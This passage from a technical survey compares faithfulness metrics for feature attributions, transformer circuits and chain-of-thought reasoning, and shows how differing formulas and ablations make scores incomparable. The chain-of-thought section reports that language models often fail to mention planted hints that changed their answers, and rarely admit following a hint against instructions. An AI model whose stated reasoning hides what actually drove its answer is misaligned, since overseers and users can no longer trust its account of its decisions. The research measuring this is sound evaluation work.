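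*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) measures the probability of the correct label instead of the predicted label. The two labels are the same when the model is right. Suppose a two-class model gives the wrong label a probability of 90%, and removing the marked word cuts that to 30%. Comprehensiveness is then 0.60 for the predicted label and −0.60 for the correct one. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using correct labels in faithfulness tests, because an explanation should also account for the model's mistakes. *Explanation Bias is a Product* also describes sufficiency as removing the marked tokens, but its formula keeps them, so readers can only tell from the code which score it reports.

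*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) calls comprehensiveness "sensitivity", but the metrics named average sensitivity and max sensitivity measure robustness.

#### AOPC

The *area over the perturbation curve*, or AOPC, extends comprehensiveness to a whole ranking. The researcher removes the highest-ranked feature, then the top two, and so on through all N features, and averages the drops:

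AOPC = (1/N) Σᵢ [s(x) − s(top i features removed)]

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula for comprehensiveness and computes sufficiency by removing the lowest-ranked features first. The original version, by Samek and colleagues, also counts the step before any feature is removed, so its denominator is N + 1 if all features are eventually removed. With four features, this changes a score of 0.75 to 0.60, which readers can easily convert back.

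Other differences are harder to undo. *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution* (2026) averages absolute changes, which discards the signs. *Interventional Analysis of Evidence Faithfulness in Generative Cloud Removal* (2026) uses the name for an average loss of image quality when 10 to 40% of the evidence comes from a different scene. *DocXEval* (2026) replaces features with reference values for AOPC but adds random noise to the inputs for infidelity, so a conflict between the two scores could come from the formulas or from the perturbations.

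AOPC depends only on the order of the features. In *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution*, three methods give different attributions for a model of mobile prices but rank the features identically, and all three get an AOPC of 0.980. Removing features in random order gives 0.666, so even a random ranking would get most of the 0.980.

### Why AOPC does not carry over between models

Edin and colleagues show with two linear models that a perfect explanation can get different scores on different models:

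- f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄
- f₂ = 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

At the input (1, 1, 1, 1), both models output 1, and the correct attributions are the coefficients. For f₁, the successive drops are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, and their average is 0.75. For f₂, they are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and their average is 0.90. The second model looks better explained only because it relies on fewer features.

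Interactions between features can widen the gap. Edin and colleagues built an "either" model, in which either feature of a pair is enough to keep the pair's contribution, and a "both" model, in which both features are necessary. Across all possible rankings of the features, AOPC runs from 0.325 to 0.600 for the "either" model and from 0.650 to 0.925 for the "both" model, so even the worst ranking for the "both" model scores higher than the best ranking for the "either" model.

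Their remedy is to find the lowest and highest AOPC that any ranking could achieve for the given model and input, and rescale:

normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The correct attributions for f₁ and f₂ now both score 1.

They tested this on twelve language models, five text data sets and eight attribution methods. On short Yelp reviews, the upper limit of AOPC was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be near the maximum for the first and poor for the second. Normalization changed the ranking of models much more than the ranking of methods within a model. For comprehensiveness, Kendall's rank correlation between models' raw and normalized scores ranged from 0.93 on film reviews down to 0.25 on news articles. Barring ties, 0.25 means that about three in eight pairs of models swapped places. For attribution methods within a model, the correlations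 were between 0.81 and 0.99 across both metrics.

This pattern follows from the formula. For one model and one input, normalization subtracts a constant and divides by another, so it can't change the ranking of the methods. It can change the ranking only after averaging, because inputs with a narrow range between the limits then count for more.

Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that compare AOPC across models, and argue that those studies' conclusions may need re-examining. They recommend normalizing the scores unless the only aim is to rank methods within one model. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* compares models before and after pruning, which could change the scores' limits as well as the explanations.

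Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of the features, which is impractical beyond about a dozen features. An approximate search took around ten minutes per 512-token input for a small model on one A100 chip, and the news data needed a search 200 times as wide as the other data sets. Normalization also doesn't address the fact that removing words creates text unlike the model's training data, so the score may drop because the text is strange.

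### Testing the metrics themselves

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, proposed testing metrics by their *diagnosticity*, the probability that a metric gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations. Since nobody knows which real explanation is more faithful, they paired explanations from standard methods with random ones and assumed that the random ones were nearly always less faithful. They drew 8,000 pairs for each combination of three text data sets and two models.

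| Metric | Average diagnosticity, BERT | Average diagnosticity, CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% |
| Correlation of importance with output | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Share of tokens removed before the decision flips | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Whether removing the top token flips the decision | 8.1% | 10.5% |

The last metric does far worse than chance because it can only be 0 or 1, so most pairs tie, and a tie counts as a failure. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which also take little compute.

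Comparison with random numbers is an easy test, though, and a metric can pass it without being able to rank two real methods. For one film review, sufficiency ranked the explanation from LIME, a common attribution method, last of four, while the share of tokens removed before the prediction changed ranked it first. The test may also favour some metrics, because one of the methods that supplied the "faithful" explanations scores each word by the drop in probability when that word is removed, which is comprehensiveness for a single word.

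The name "diagnosticity" also already covers different quantities. Zhao and Aletras report 0.394 for normalized comprehensiveness, about half the figure that Chan and colleagues report for comprehensiveness. The gap remains on a data set that both groups used with a BERT model (0.409 against 0.754). Normalization can't be the cause, since both explanations in a pair concern the same input and their scores are divided by the same number. But Zhao and Aletras also set negative drops to zero, which can create ties, and they used a different set of attribution methods. Their own "soft" metrics, which blank out part of each word's representation in proportion to its attribution, reached 0.529 and 0.462. Both scored higher than their hard counterparts, but this is little evidence of whether they are better than the metrics that Chan and colleagues tested.

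#### Explanations that should be perfect

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tried to make up for the missing ground truth by using decision trees, because anyone can read a tree's path to each prediction. They trained two trees to predict a number from the shapes in an image, one on plain black backgrounds and one on textured ones. Their "true" explanation marks the pixels tested along the tree's path to the prediction. They applied four metrics to 2,000 images of each kind.

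| Metric | Value they expected | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation (AOPC) | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86 million |

They concluded that current metrics are "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

The scores support a weaker conclusion. A perfect explanation need not reach an AOPC of 1, as the 0.75 for f₁ shows. The pixel weights are also a problem. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues took them from *impurity*, which decision trees use to choose splits, but infidelity requires weights that add up to changes in the output. An explanation can identify exactly the right pixels and still score very badly on infidelity because its weights are in the wrong units. The fall in faithfulness correlation from 0.79 to 0.30 is more worrying, since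 correlation doesn't depend on units. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the fall to the unnatural images that the perturbations produce on textured backgrounds.

Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, tested metrics on tabular data. They started from the correct attributions for a linear model and reassigned a growing share of them to the wrong inputs, which should make a working metric's score steadily worse. The area under an ablation curve worsened steadily, but PGI and *bottleneck distance*, which compares the overall shape of two sets of explanations, did not.

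They then used the three metrics to rank explanations on five data sets, with three attribution methods, four baselines for each method, and random explanations as a control. The rankings showed little agreement. Some of the disagreement was predictable, because they used bottleneck distance to score each set of explanations by its similarity to the others. If most of the sets are bad, a bad one will probably rank first.

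The instability within PGI is harder to justify. On a spam data set, one baseline scored best up to k = 11 perturbed features, another from 12 to 41, and a third above that. With one kind of noise, random explanations scored better than real ones. Barr and colleagues call the lack of agreement a "wake-up call", but they also suggest that the right metric may depend on the context.

### Broken measurements or different claims?

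Shanklin and colleagues argue that people should expect several faithfulness metrics. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, but only a definite claim can be accurate, and a list of marked words doesn't make one by itself. It could mean that the prediction depends on those words, which comprehensiveness tests, or that those words are enough for the prediction, which sufficiency tests. In the worked example, "x₁ is nearly enough" and "the model needs x₂" are both fair descriptions of the model. On this view, looking for one correct metric is a mistake, and researchers should justify their choice of metric by the explanation's purpose.

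This seems right about conflicts between families, and it weakens the expectation that a true explanation should score perfectly on every metric. It doesn't justify a metric whose scores fail to worsen as explanations get worse, or a ranking that changes between k = 11 and k = 12 when nobody has a reason to prefer either value. Shanklin and colleagues accept that such errors can occur, and leave open whether some choices, such as what replaces a removed feature, are part of the claim or part of the measurement.

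Their test case is credit, where a US lender that rejects an application must state the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile. Their method divides the difference in risk score among factors such as credit history, using *Shapley values*, which average a factor's effect over every order in which the factors could change. The lender then reports the factors with the largest shares.

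The choice of reference profile depends partly on the purpose of the notice, which is to explain why the applicant fell short. For that reason, and because a regulatory example uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score, Shanklin and colleagues favour a profile near the approval line. The bank's researchers allow that choice, but their illustration uses a stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile of every factor.

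Interactions between factors are harder to handle. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 points of risk, but only together, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 points each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet fixing either credit history or credit use would remove 4 points, more than fixing either of the listed factors. If the figure for credit use were an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

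Sufficiency and comprehensiveness favour different pairs of reasons for the same notice. The bank's two reasons score highest on sufficiency because they account for 5.5 of the 9.5 points on their own, more than any other pair. But correcting them would remove 5.5 points, while correcting credit use and late payments would remove 7, so that pair scores higher on comprehensiveness. Comprehensiveness is more useful here to an applicant who wants to know what to fix.

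Still, it isn't the right metric for every notice. If either a short history or high credit use were enough to trigger the 4 points, fixing only one would not change the score, just as removing x₁ alone did not. A notice that selected factors by their individual effects would therefore omit both.

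## Comparing faithfulness scores of circuits

Researchers test a feature attribution by changing the model's input. They usually test a circuit by keeping the input and ablating everything in the model outside the circuit, and they call the circuit faithful if the output barely changes. But ablation methods and the formulas for measuring the change vary between papers, so the same circuit can score below 0% in one test and above 100% in another.

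### How researchers score a circuit

The most studied circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022), which examines how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John got to the shop, John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary", the *indirect object*. The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 *attention heads*, components that move information between positions in the text. Each head belongs to the circuit only at certain positions.

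They scored the circuit in four steps:

1. Run the full model on many such sentences and record the *logit difference*, which is the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. The average was 3.56.
2. Run the model on sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names, so that no name is the obvious answer. Average each head's output over these sentences.
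3. Run the model on the original sentences again, but replace the output of every head outside the circuit with its average. The heads in the circuit compute as usual from whatever now reaches them.
4. Average the new logit differences and compare the result with 3.56.

The circuit's average was 0.46 lower, or about 3.10. That is 87% of 3.56, the figure that later papers usually cite.

The original paper, however, defines faithfulness as a difference rather than a percentage. Wang and colleagues use |F(M) − F(C)|, where F is the average logit difference, M is the model and C is the circuit, so the score is 0.46 and lower is better. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes the metric as the percentage of the logit difference recovered, F(C)/F(M). *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that find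 circuits, describes it as a difference. Both descriptions fit the published numbers, but only because this circuit's average logit difference is lower than the model's. A circuit with an average of 4.02 would also differ from the model by 0.46, but it would recover 113%.

Readers who expect a percentage can also mistake a good score for a bad one. Wang and colleagues give a simpler comparison circuit a "faithfulness score of 0.1" and call this comparable to their own circuit's score. On the scale that most later papers use, 0.1 would mean the circuit recovers almost nothing.

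The paper also reports a second 87%, for which higher is worse. GPT-2 has backup heads that start copying the right name when the main name-copying heads are missing. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the main ones, the logit difference fell by only 5%. A circuit could leave out such backups and still be faithful, so they also removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compared the resulting logit differences. For the worst set of heads they found, the two were 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the full model's original 3.56. They call this gap the *incompleteness score*.

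### Six choices in the ablation

Miller and colleagues break an ablation down into six choices:

| Choice | Options | Original test of the indirect-object circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, attention heads, feed-forward blocks, single neurons, sparse autoencoder features | Heads |
| Component type | Nodes (a component's whole output), edges (the connection from one component to another) or whole paths from input to output | Nodes |
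| Value | Zeros, random noise, a mean over other inputs, or activations from one other input (*resampling*) | Mean |
| Token positions | All positions, or only those that the circuit's definition specifies | Specified positions |
| Direction | Run a normal prompt and destroy information, or run an altered prompt and restore information | Destroy |
| Set | Ablate the circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

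They list the six choices made in each of seven earlier studies, and no two studies made the same set. The seven scores therefore differ in the comparison item of the six-item specification, regardless of their formulas.

The result expected of a good circuit depends on whether researchers ablate or restore activations, and on which components they change. Ablating everything outside the circuit should preserve the model's performance, while ablating the circuit should destroy it. Researchers can also run the model on an altered prompt and restore the circuit's normal activations, which should bring the performance back. This is probably an easier test to pass, because information from the normal prompt can then travel through connections outside the circuit.

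Miller and colleagues retested the indirect-object circuit with other choices:

| Change | Percentage of the logit difference recovered |
|---|---|
| Edges instead of nodes | Much higher, with a median well over 100% at the specified positions |
| Resampled values instead of means | Lower, though with edges the difference was not statistically significant |
| All token positions instead of the specified ones | Lower |
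| More three-name sentences in the mean | Higher |
| Sentences that mention the repeated name first, instead of the answer first | Higher |

Some combinations gave scores below 0%. They worry most about the median above 100%, because it came from testing edges at specified positions, which comes closest to what the original paper claims about the circuit.

No fixed factor can correct for the choice between nodes and edges, because that choice can raise or lower the score. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models. Keeping every outgoing edge of the selected components, instead of only the selected edges, raised the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Testing only the exact edges therefore gave these circuits lower scores, whereas it gave the indirect-object circuit a higher one.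 This is probably because the extra edges can help or hurt the right answer. GPT-2, for example, has heads that consistently push against the right name.

Two of the six choices have a natural answer. Miller and colleagues recommend testing edges if the circuit's definition lists edges, and testing specified positions if it lists positions. The replacement value is harder to choose because it partly determines the circuit's task. Mean and resampled values preserve whatever the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next. Zeros remove this shared information too, so a circuit tested with zeros must produce both the information that the answer is a name and the information about which name is right, while a circuit tested with means only has to produce the latter.

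Miller and colleagues demonstrate this on a tiny model compiled from a program, so its algorithm is known exactly. The model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. The circuit needs this connection when its values are replaced with zeros, which destroys the information, but not when they are resampled, which replaces them with identical values. An earlier study had tested three automatic circuit-finding methods that used resampling, but graded them against the circuit for zeros, and none of them fully recovered it. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work with connections and graded all three against the circuit for resampling, and all three got perfect marks.

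### Four formulas

Papers compare the ablated output with the full model's output in at least four ways. Suppose the average logit difference (m) is 4 for the full model (M), 3 for the circuit (C) and 1 for the *empty circuit* (∅), which is the model with everything ablated.

| Score | Formula | Result | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage recovered | m(C) / m(M) | 75% | 100%, or as high as possible |
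| Ratio normalized by the empty circuit | (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)) | 67% | 100%, or as high as possible |
| Absolute difference | \|m(M) − m(C)\| | 1 | 0 |
| KL divergence | Σ p(M) log [p(M) / p(C)], over all possible next tokens | Needs the full probabilities | 0 |

As with loss recovered, readers can convert one ratio into the other only if the paper publishes the raw values, including the empty circuit's.

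The empty circuit's value depends on the ablation. If the replacement activations come from a sentence in which the other name is right, the empty circuit will score the wrong name higher. If its value were −4 instead of 1, the normalized ratio would be 7/8, or 88%. Miller and colleagues found a similar shift in a real circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. When they replaced all activations with mean values, the model's answer was right about a third of the time, as expected from random guessing. It was never right with resampled values, because the replacement prompt always named an athlete from a different sport.

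For a fixed model, ablation and set of prompts, the two ratios rank circuits in the same order, provided the full model's average is above both zero and the empty circuit's. The absolute difference can rank them differently. A second circuit with a logit difference of 5.5 would recover 138%, or 150% after normalization, and its absolute difference from the model would be 1.5. It is better than the first circuit if higher percentages are better, but worse if the aim is to match the model. Papers that report a percentage should therefore specify whether higher is better or closer to 100% is better.

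KL divergence compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so it can detect changes that don't affect the logit difference. Suppose the model gives "Mary" 60%, "John" 20% and "the" 20%, while the circuit gives them 30%, 10% and 60%. Both make "Mary" three times as likely as "John", so the logit difference is the same and the circuit recovers 100% of it. But the KL divergence is 0.33, because the circuit gives the two names a combined probability of 40%, compared with the model's 80%.

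When two faithfulness scores use different formulas and different ablations, it is hard to tell how much each contributes to the gap between them. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) retested the 26-head circuit with the normalized ratio and got 0.956 with mean values and 0.644 with resampled values. The original score was 87%. Normalization alone probably doesn't explain the rise from 87% to 0.956. To turn 3.10 and 3.56 into 0.956, the empty circuit would need a logit difference of about −6.9, a preference for the wrong name almost twice as strong as the full model's preference for the right one. Averages over unrelated names should leave little preference either way. A larger sample of three-name sentences may account for part of the gap, since the original test used only about seven per sentence structure.

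### Averaging over prompts

Even with the same ablation and basic formula, a circuit's faithfulness score depends on whether we average over prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of means | (3 + 1) / (4 + 0.5) | 89% |
| Mean of ratios | (75% + 200%) / 2 | 138% |
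| Difference of means | \|2.25 − 2\| | 0.25 |
| Mean of differences | (1 + 0.5) / 2 | 0.75 |

The original 87% is a ratio of means. Miller and colleagues report that the mean of ratios for the same circuit is substantially higher. The 0.46 is a difference of means, which lets errors in opposite directions cancel. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, instead average the distances measured on each prompt, so opposite errors on different prompts don't cancel. They also allow squared distances or KL divergence. These distances are also called "faithfulness", and lower is better for all of them.

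Miller and colleagues found that the indirect-object circuit's faithfulness score reached tens of thousands of percent on a few prompts. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and they recommended reporting the worst case along with the average.

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue that most of this variance is harmless. They measure *unfaithfulness*, the distance of the normalized ratio from 1, separately for each prompt. For one sentence in a test of subject–verb agreement, unfaithfulness was 0.27 for a circuit with 31 edges but rose to around 80 for some larger circuits, although adding edges should lower it. Such extreme values mostly occurred where the denominator, the full model's effect, was close to zero. Without the division, the gap between circuit and model instead tended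 to be larger for prompts where the full model's effect was larger.

Small denominators cause the same problem here as in the per-sample version of explained variance. If the full model's effect is 0.01, a gap of 0.2 becomes an unfaithfulness of 20. Small denominators convincingly explain the extreme values, but they explain the spread among ordinary prompts less well. Miller and colleagues report that scores for the middle half of the prompts span up to 50 percentage points, and a few tiny denominators can't produce a range that wide. A ratio of means avoids most of the problems caused by small denominators, and a plot of the unnormalized gaps shows whether the circuit does badly on particular prompts.

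The choice of prompts matters too. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found two groups of sentence templates whose circuits shared almost no edges. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a circuit from one version of a task still works on another. They first redrew the test prompts repeatedly to estimate a *noise floor*, the amount a score varies by chance. They counted a transfer as failed only if the score fell short by more than the larger of the two versions' noise floors. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of versions, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7.

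In one task, the model reads which object is in which box and then has to recall the contents of one box. A circuit for recalling the first object scored 0.93 when the question was about that object and 0.27 when it was about the eighth. Two faithfulness scores for "the same task" may therefore be incomparable because the prompts are worded differently. Readers also need a noise floor to tell whether scores as close as 0.87 and 0.89 differ.

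A high score also doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues ran a standard circuit-finding method on an equal mixture of arithmetic problems and questions about boxes, and the circuit it found scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit found using only arithmetic scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one found using only boxes scored 0.12 on arithmetic. The mixed circuit therefore probably combines two mechanisms.

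### CPR and CMD

Mueller and colleagues observe that researchers use "faithfulness" for two different aims. Some want to find the components that help a model do a task. Others want to find every component that affects the task, including those that make the model worse at it. MIB therefore replaces the term with two scores, both of which use the normalized ratio. Write f(Cₖ) for the ratio of a circuit that contains a share k of the model's edges. Then

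CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

The *integrated circuit performance ratio*, or CPR, is the area under the curve of f, and higher is better. The *integrated circuit-model distance*, or CMD, is the area between that curve and 1, and 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues approximate both areas by measuring f at ten sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges and joining the points with straight lines. Both scores measure how well a method finds circuits, so neither can be compared with the faithfulness of a single circuit.

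If f never rises above 1, CMD equals 1 − CPR. The second score adds information only when some circuits outperform the full model, which happens when those circuits leave out components that hurt performance.

Neither score has fixed limits for a real model, so the scores of a useless method are a helpful baseline. A method whose circuits recover nothing until they contain more than half the edges, and everything only when they contain all of them, would have a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. Random circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 have exactly these values.

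Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) give a reason to object to CMD in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. Their new method had an average CPR of 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG, an established method, but did only about as well as EAP-IG on CMD. For CMD, researchers choose components by the absolute size of their estimated importance. Edin and colleagues suggest that their method is better at distinguishing helpful components from harmful ones, which improves CPR but not CMD.

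That objection is fair if the aim is to find the components that help, but weaker if the aim is to explain what the model does, because the harmful components are part of that explanation. Circuits with a CPR far above 1 do the task much better than the model, so they describe the model poorly.

Because components are chosen differently for each score, the two scores can also describe different circuits. When both are computed on the same circuits, CMD is at least the distance between CPR and 1. On the indirect-object task in Gemma-2, EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04, but the CMD would have to be at least about 2.2 if both scores came from the same circuits. Together, the two scores therefore aren't evidence that one circuit both performs well and matches the model.

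Both scores also give little weight to small circuits, which are usually the ones people want to study. Because k runs from 0 to 1 on a linear scale, circuits with more than 10% of the edges account for 90% of the area. If a method's circuits recovered nothing at any size up to 5% of the edges and everything from 10% upwards, its CMD would be 0.07, much better than the best result of 0.18 that Mueller and colleagues report for a set of hard science questions. Anyone who needs a small circuit can learn more from f at that size than from either area.

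### The right answer or the model's answer

The logit difference is the right answer's logit minus a wrong answer's, even when the model prefers the wrong answer. If the model prefers the wrong name by 1 and the circuit prefers the right name by 1, the circuit raises its average logit difference by disagreeing with the model. Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that an explanation should account for a model's mistakes applies here too.

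Zhang and colleagues measured how often circuits choose the same answer as the model, separately for prompts that the model gets right and wrong. These are their results for the 26-head circuit:

| Replacement values | Normalized ratio | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Resampled | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |

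The failures barely lower the average because GPT-2 rarely makes mistakes on this task. In one of the test sets, it makes 225 errors on 26,000 prompts, so a circuit that reproduced none of them would lose less than one percentage point of overall agreement.

Resampling makes the circuit look worse on average but better at reproducing errors. Some of this improvement may be due to chance, because a circuit that chooses the wrong name more often will also match more of the model's errors. The model's errors also tend to have narrow margins, so any small disturbance can flip them. But when Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that had equally narrow margins, the circuits they tested for this task still reproduced the errors less often than the correct answers.

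They also found that much of the problem came from what the circuit left out. With mean values, adding 63 combinations of head and position raised the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts. Agreement on the prompts that the model gets right fell by only 0.41 percentage points. A paper that reports only the average logit difference would give readers little reason to look for these missing heads.

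### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Researchers also use faithfulness to choose between circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how often this leads to the wrong choice. They compared pairs of circuits with the same number of components and scored each circuit's faithfulness by KL divergence on one set of prompts. They then used separate prompts to check how well each circuit reproduced the model's behaviour, mostly by counting how often it gave the model's answer. They call a pair *misranked* if the circuit with the better faithfulness score does worse on this second test.

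They ran four automatic circuit-finding methods on four tasks in pretrained language models. With resampled values, faithfulness misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of the pairs, depending on the method. Across all four methods, the misranking rate varied little with the formula, from 16.4% with logit differences to 17.6% with probability differences and 18.0% with KL divergence. It varied more with the replacement values, and the rate with KL divergence rose to 27.6% with means and 41.2% with zeros.

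These rates are less alarming than they look. The second test always used resampled values, so part of the rise for means and zeros comes from scoring the circuits with one ablation and judging them with another. When both tests used resampling, the worse circuit trailed by only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points on average, depending on the method. The second test used 100 prompts with three sets of replacement values each, so for a task with one answer per prompt, a one-point gap is three answers out of 300.

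Geng and colleagues found larger errors among new circuits they made by swapping components in and out of published ones. With resampling, ranking by faithfulness put 2,879 pairs of these circuits in the wrong order, and in 333 of those pairs the worse circuit trailed by at least five points. A slightly higher faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that a circuit is better, even when both scores have the same specification.

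The researchers attribute the misrankings to the altered conditions inside the ablated model. The circuit's components still run, but some of their inputs are replaced with zeros, averages or values from other prompts, which may affect one circuit more than another. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored the normal activity on some of the connections outside the circuits. This corrected the ranking for 96 pairs, and the corrections held on new prompts. However, the search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, so a close ranking had many chances to flip. The result is good evidence that the ranking depends on activity outside the circuit, but weaker evidence that the altered conditions cause most misrankings.

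Agreement with the model's answers also depends on how it is measured, so it can't simply replace faithfulness as the standard. Two papers test the published indirect-object circuit using resampled values. Geng and colleagues represent the circuit as 963 edges and find that it gives the model's answer 99.0% of the time. Zhang and colleagues represent it as 26 heads and find 91.2% agreement on the prompts that the model gets right.

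## Comparing faithfulness rates of written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Researchers have scored its faithfulness in at least three ways: by checking whether the text acknowledges a planted hint that changed the answer, whether altering the text changes the answer, or whether the text agrees with other evidence about how the model decides. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

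### Three kinds of test

A *hint test* has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the questions on which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Have a judge, usually another language model, decide whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of the kept questions where it does.

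Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023 and found that models rarely mention the hints that sway them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied it to *reasoning models*, which developers train to write long chains of thought.

An *alteration test* changes the chain of thought instead of the question. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the text short, inserted mistakes or replaced it with filler, and checked whether the answer changed. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, object that such changes also remove information or add false information, and the model may simply be reacting to that. They change only the order of the steps:

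1. Split the chain of thought into lines.
2. Shuffle the lines several times, keeping only orders that differ enough from the original.
3. Compute the log-probability of the original answer after the original text and after each shuffled text.
4. Subtract the average for the shuffled texts from the value for the original.

If the log-probability is −0.1 with the original order and −0.5 and −0.9 after two shuffles, the score is 0.6. A higher score means that the order matters more. A model can rely on the text and still score low, for example if it needs a list of facts but doesn't need them in any particular order. The score also depends on which model is used to compute it. Yu and colleagues train a model to write better reasoning, but compute the score with a frozen copy from before the training.

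A *cross-check* compares the chain of thought with other evidence about the same model. One version, CC-SHAP, compares the feature attributions for the answer with those for the reasoning. In another, which *Position* (2026) treats as a form of self-consistency, the model has to behave on altered questions as its reasoning implies. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, use a cross-check called *normalized simulatability gain*:

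1. Show a second model, the predictor, a question and the first model's answer.
2. Ask it to predict the first model's answer to a similar question, for example about a patient who differs only in genetic risk of diabetes.
3. Repeat this with the first model's chain of thought for the original question included.
4. Divide the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible, (a_with − a_without) / (1 − a_without).

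If accuracy rises from 60% to 72%, the score is 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.30. A model that sometimes changes its answer when asked the same question again cannot score 1. If the best possible predictor is right 90% of the time, the maximum score is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. A model can therefore score lower just because its answers are less consistent.

### When the tests disagree

In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) ran a hint test and two cross-checks on the same two models. One of the cross-checks, *causal concept faithfulness*, measures how much changing each piece of information in a question shifts the answer, and how often the explanation includes that information as a reason for the answer. The score is the correlation between these two measurements. The researchers also tried telling the models to ignore any opinion the user expressed.

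| Score | Qwen3.5-9B | With instruction | Gemma-4-12B | With instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint test | 0.225 | 0.019 | 0.120 | 0.000 |
| Causal concept faithfulness | 0.274 | 0.475 | 0.335 | 0.574 |
| Normalized simulatability gain | −0.083 | −0.025 | −0.190 | 0.083 |

The instruction makes both models look less faithful on the hint test and more faithful on the cross-checks, although the cross-check gains are uncertain because the samples were small. A likely reason is that the hints have less influence overall, but a model that follows one against instructions rarely admits it. Someone who reported a single "faithfulness" score could conclude that the instruction helps or hurts, depending on the test.

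Hint tests and alteration tests can also give conflicting results for the same text. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) ran a hint test on three small models, which labelled at least 80% of the texts unfaithful in every setting. They then ran an alteration test on those texts, replacing each with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. They argue that a text that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no short text can list every influence on an answer.

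Their judge found only 31% of the acknowledgements, but the results held when they kept only texts with no hint-related words. The experiment is good evidence that the two tests measure different things. It is weaker evidence that the texts are faithful, because a misleading argument for the hinted answer can also affect the answer.

The kind of test may matter more than the exact scoring formula. In *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), three ways of scoring the same alterations correlated with one another at 0.67 or higher. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) reports correlations of only about 0.10 to 0.30 between a new metric and several existing kinds of metric, though on one model and one data set.

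### The same texts under three judges

Two hint tests can disagree even about identical texts. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, took 10,276 cases in which 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) had switched to a hinted answer. He judged every chain of thought in three ways:

- **Regex** searches for 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested", and accepts any match.
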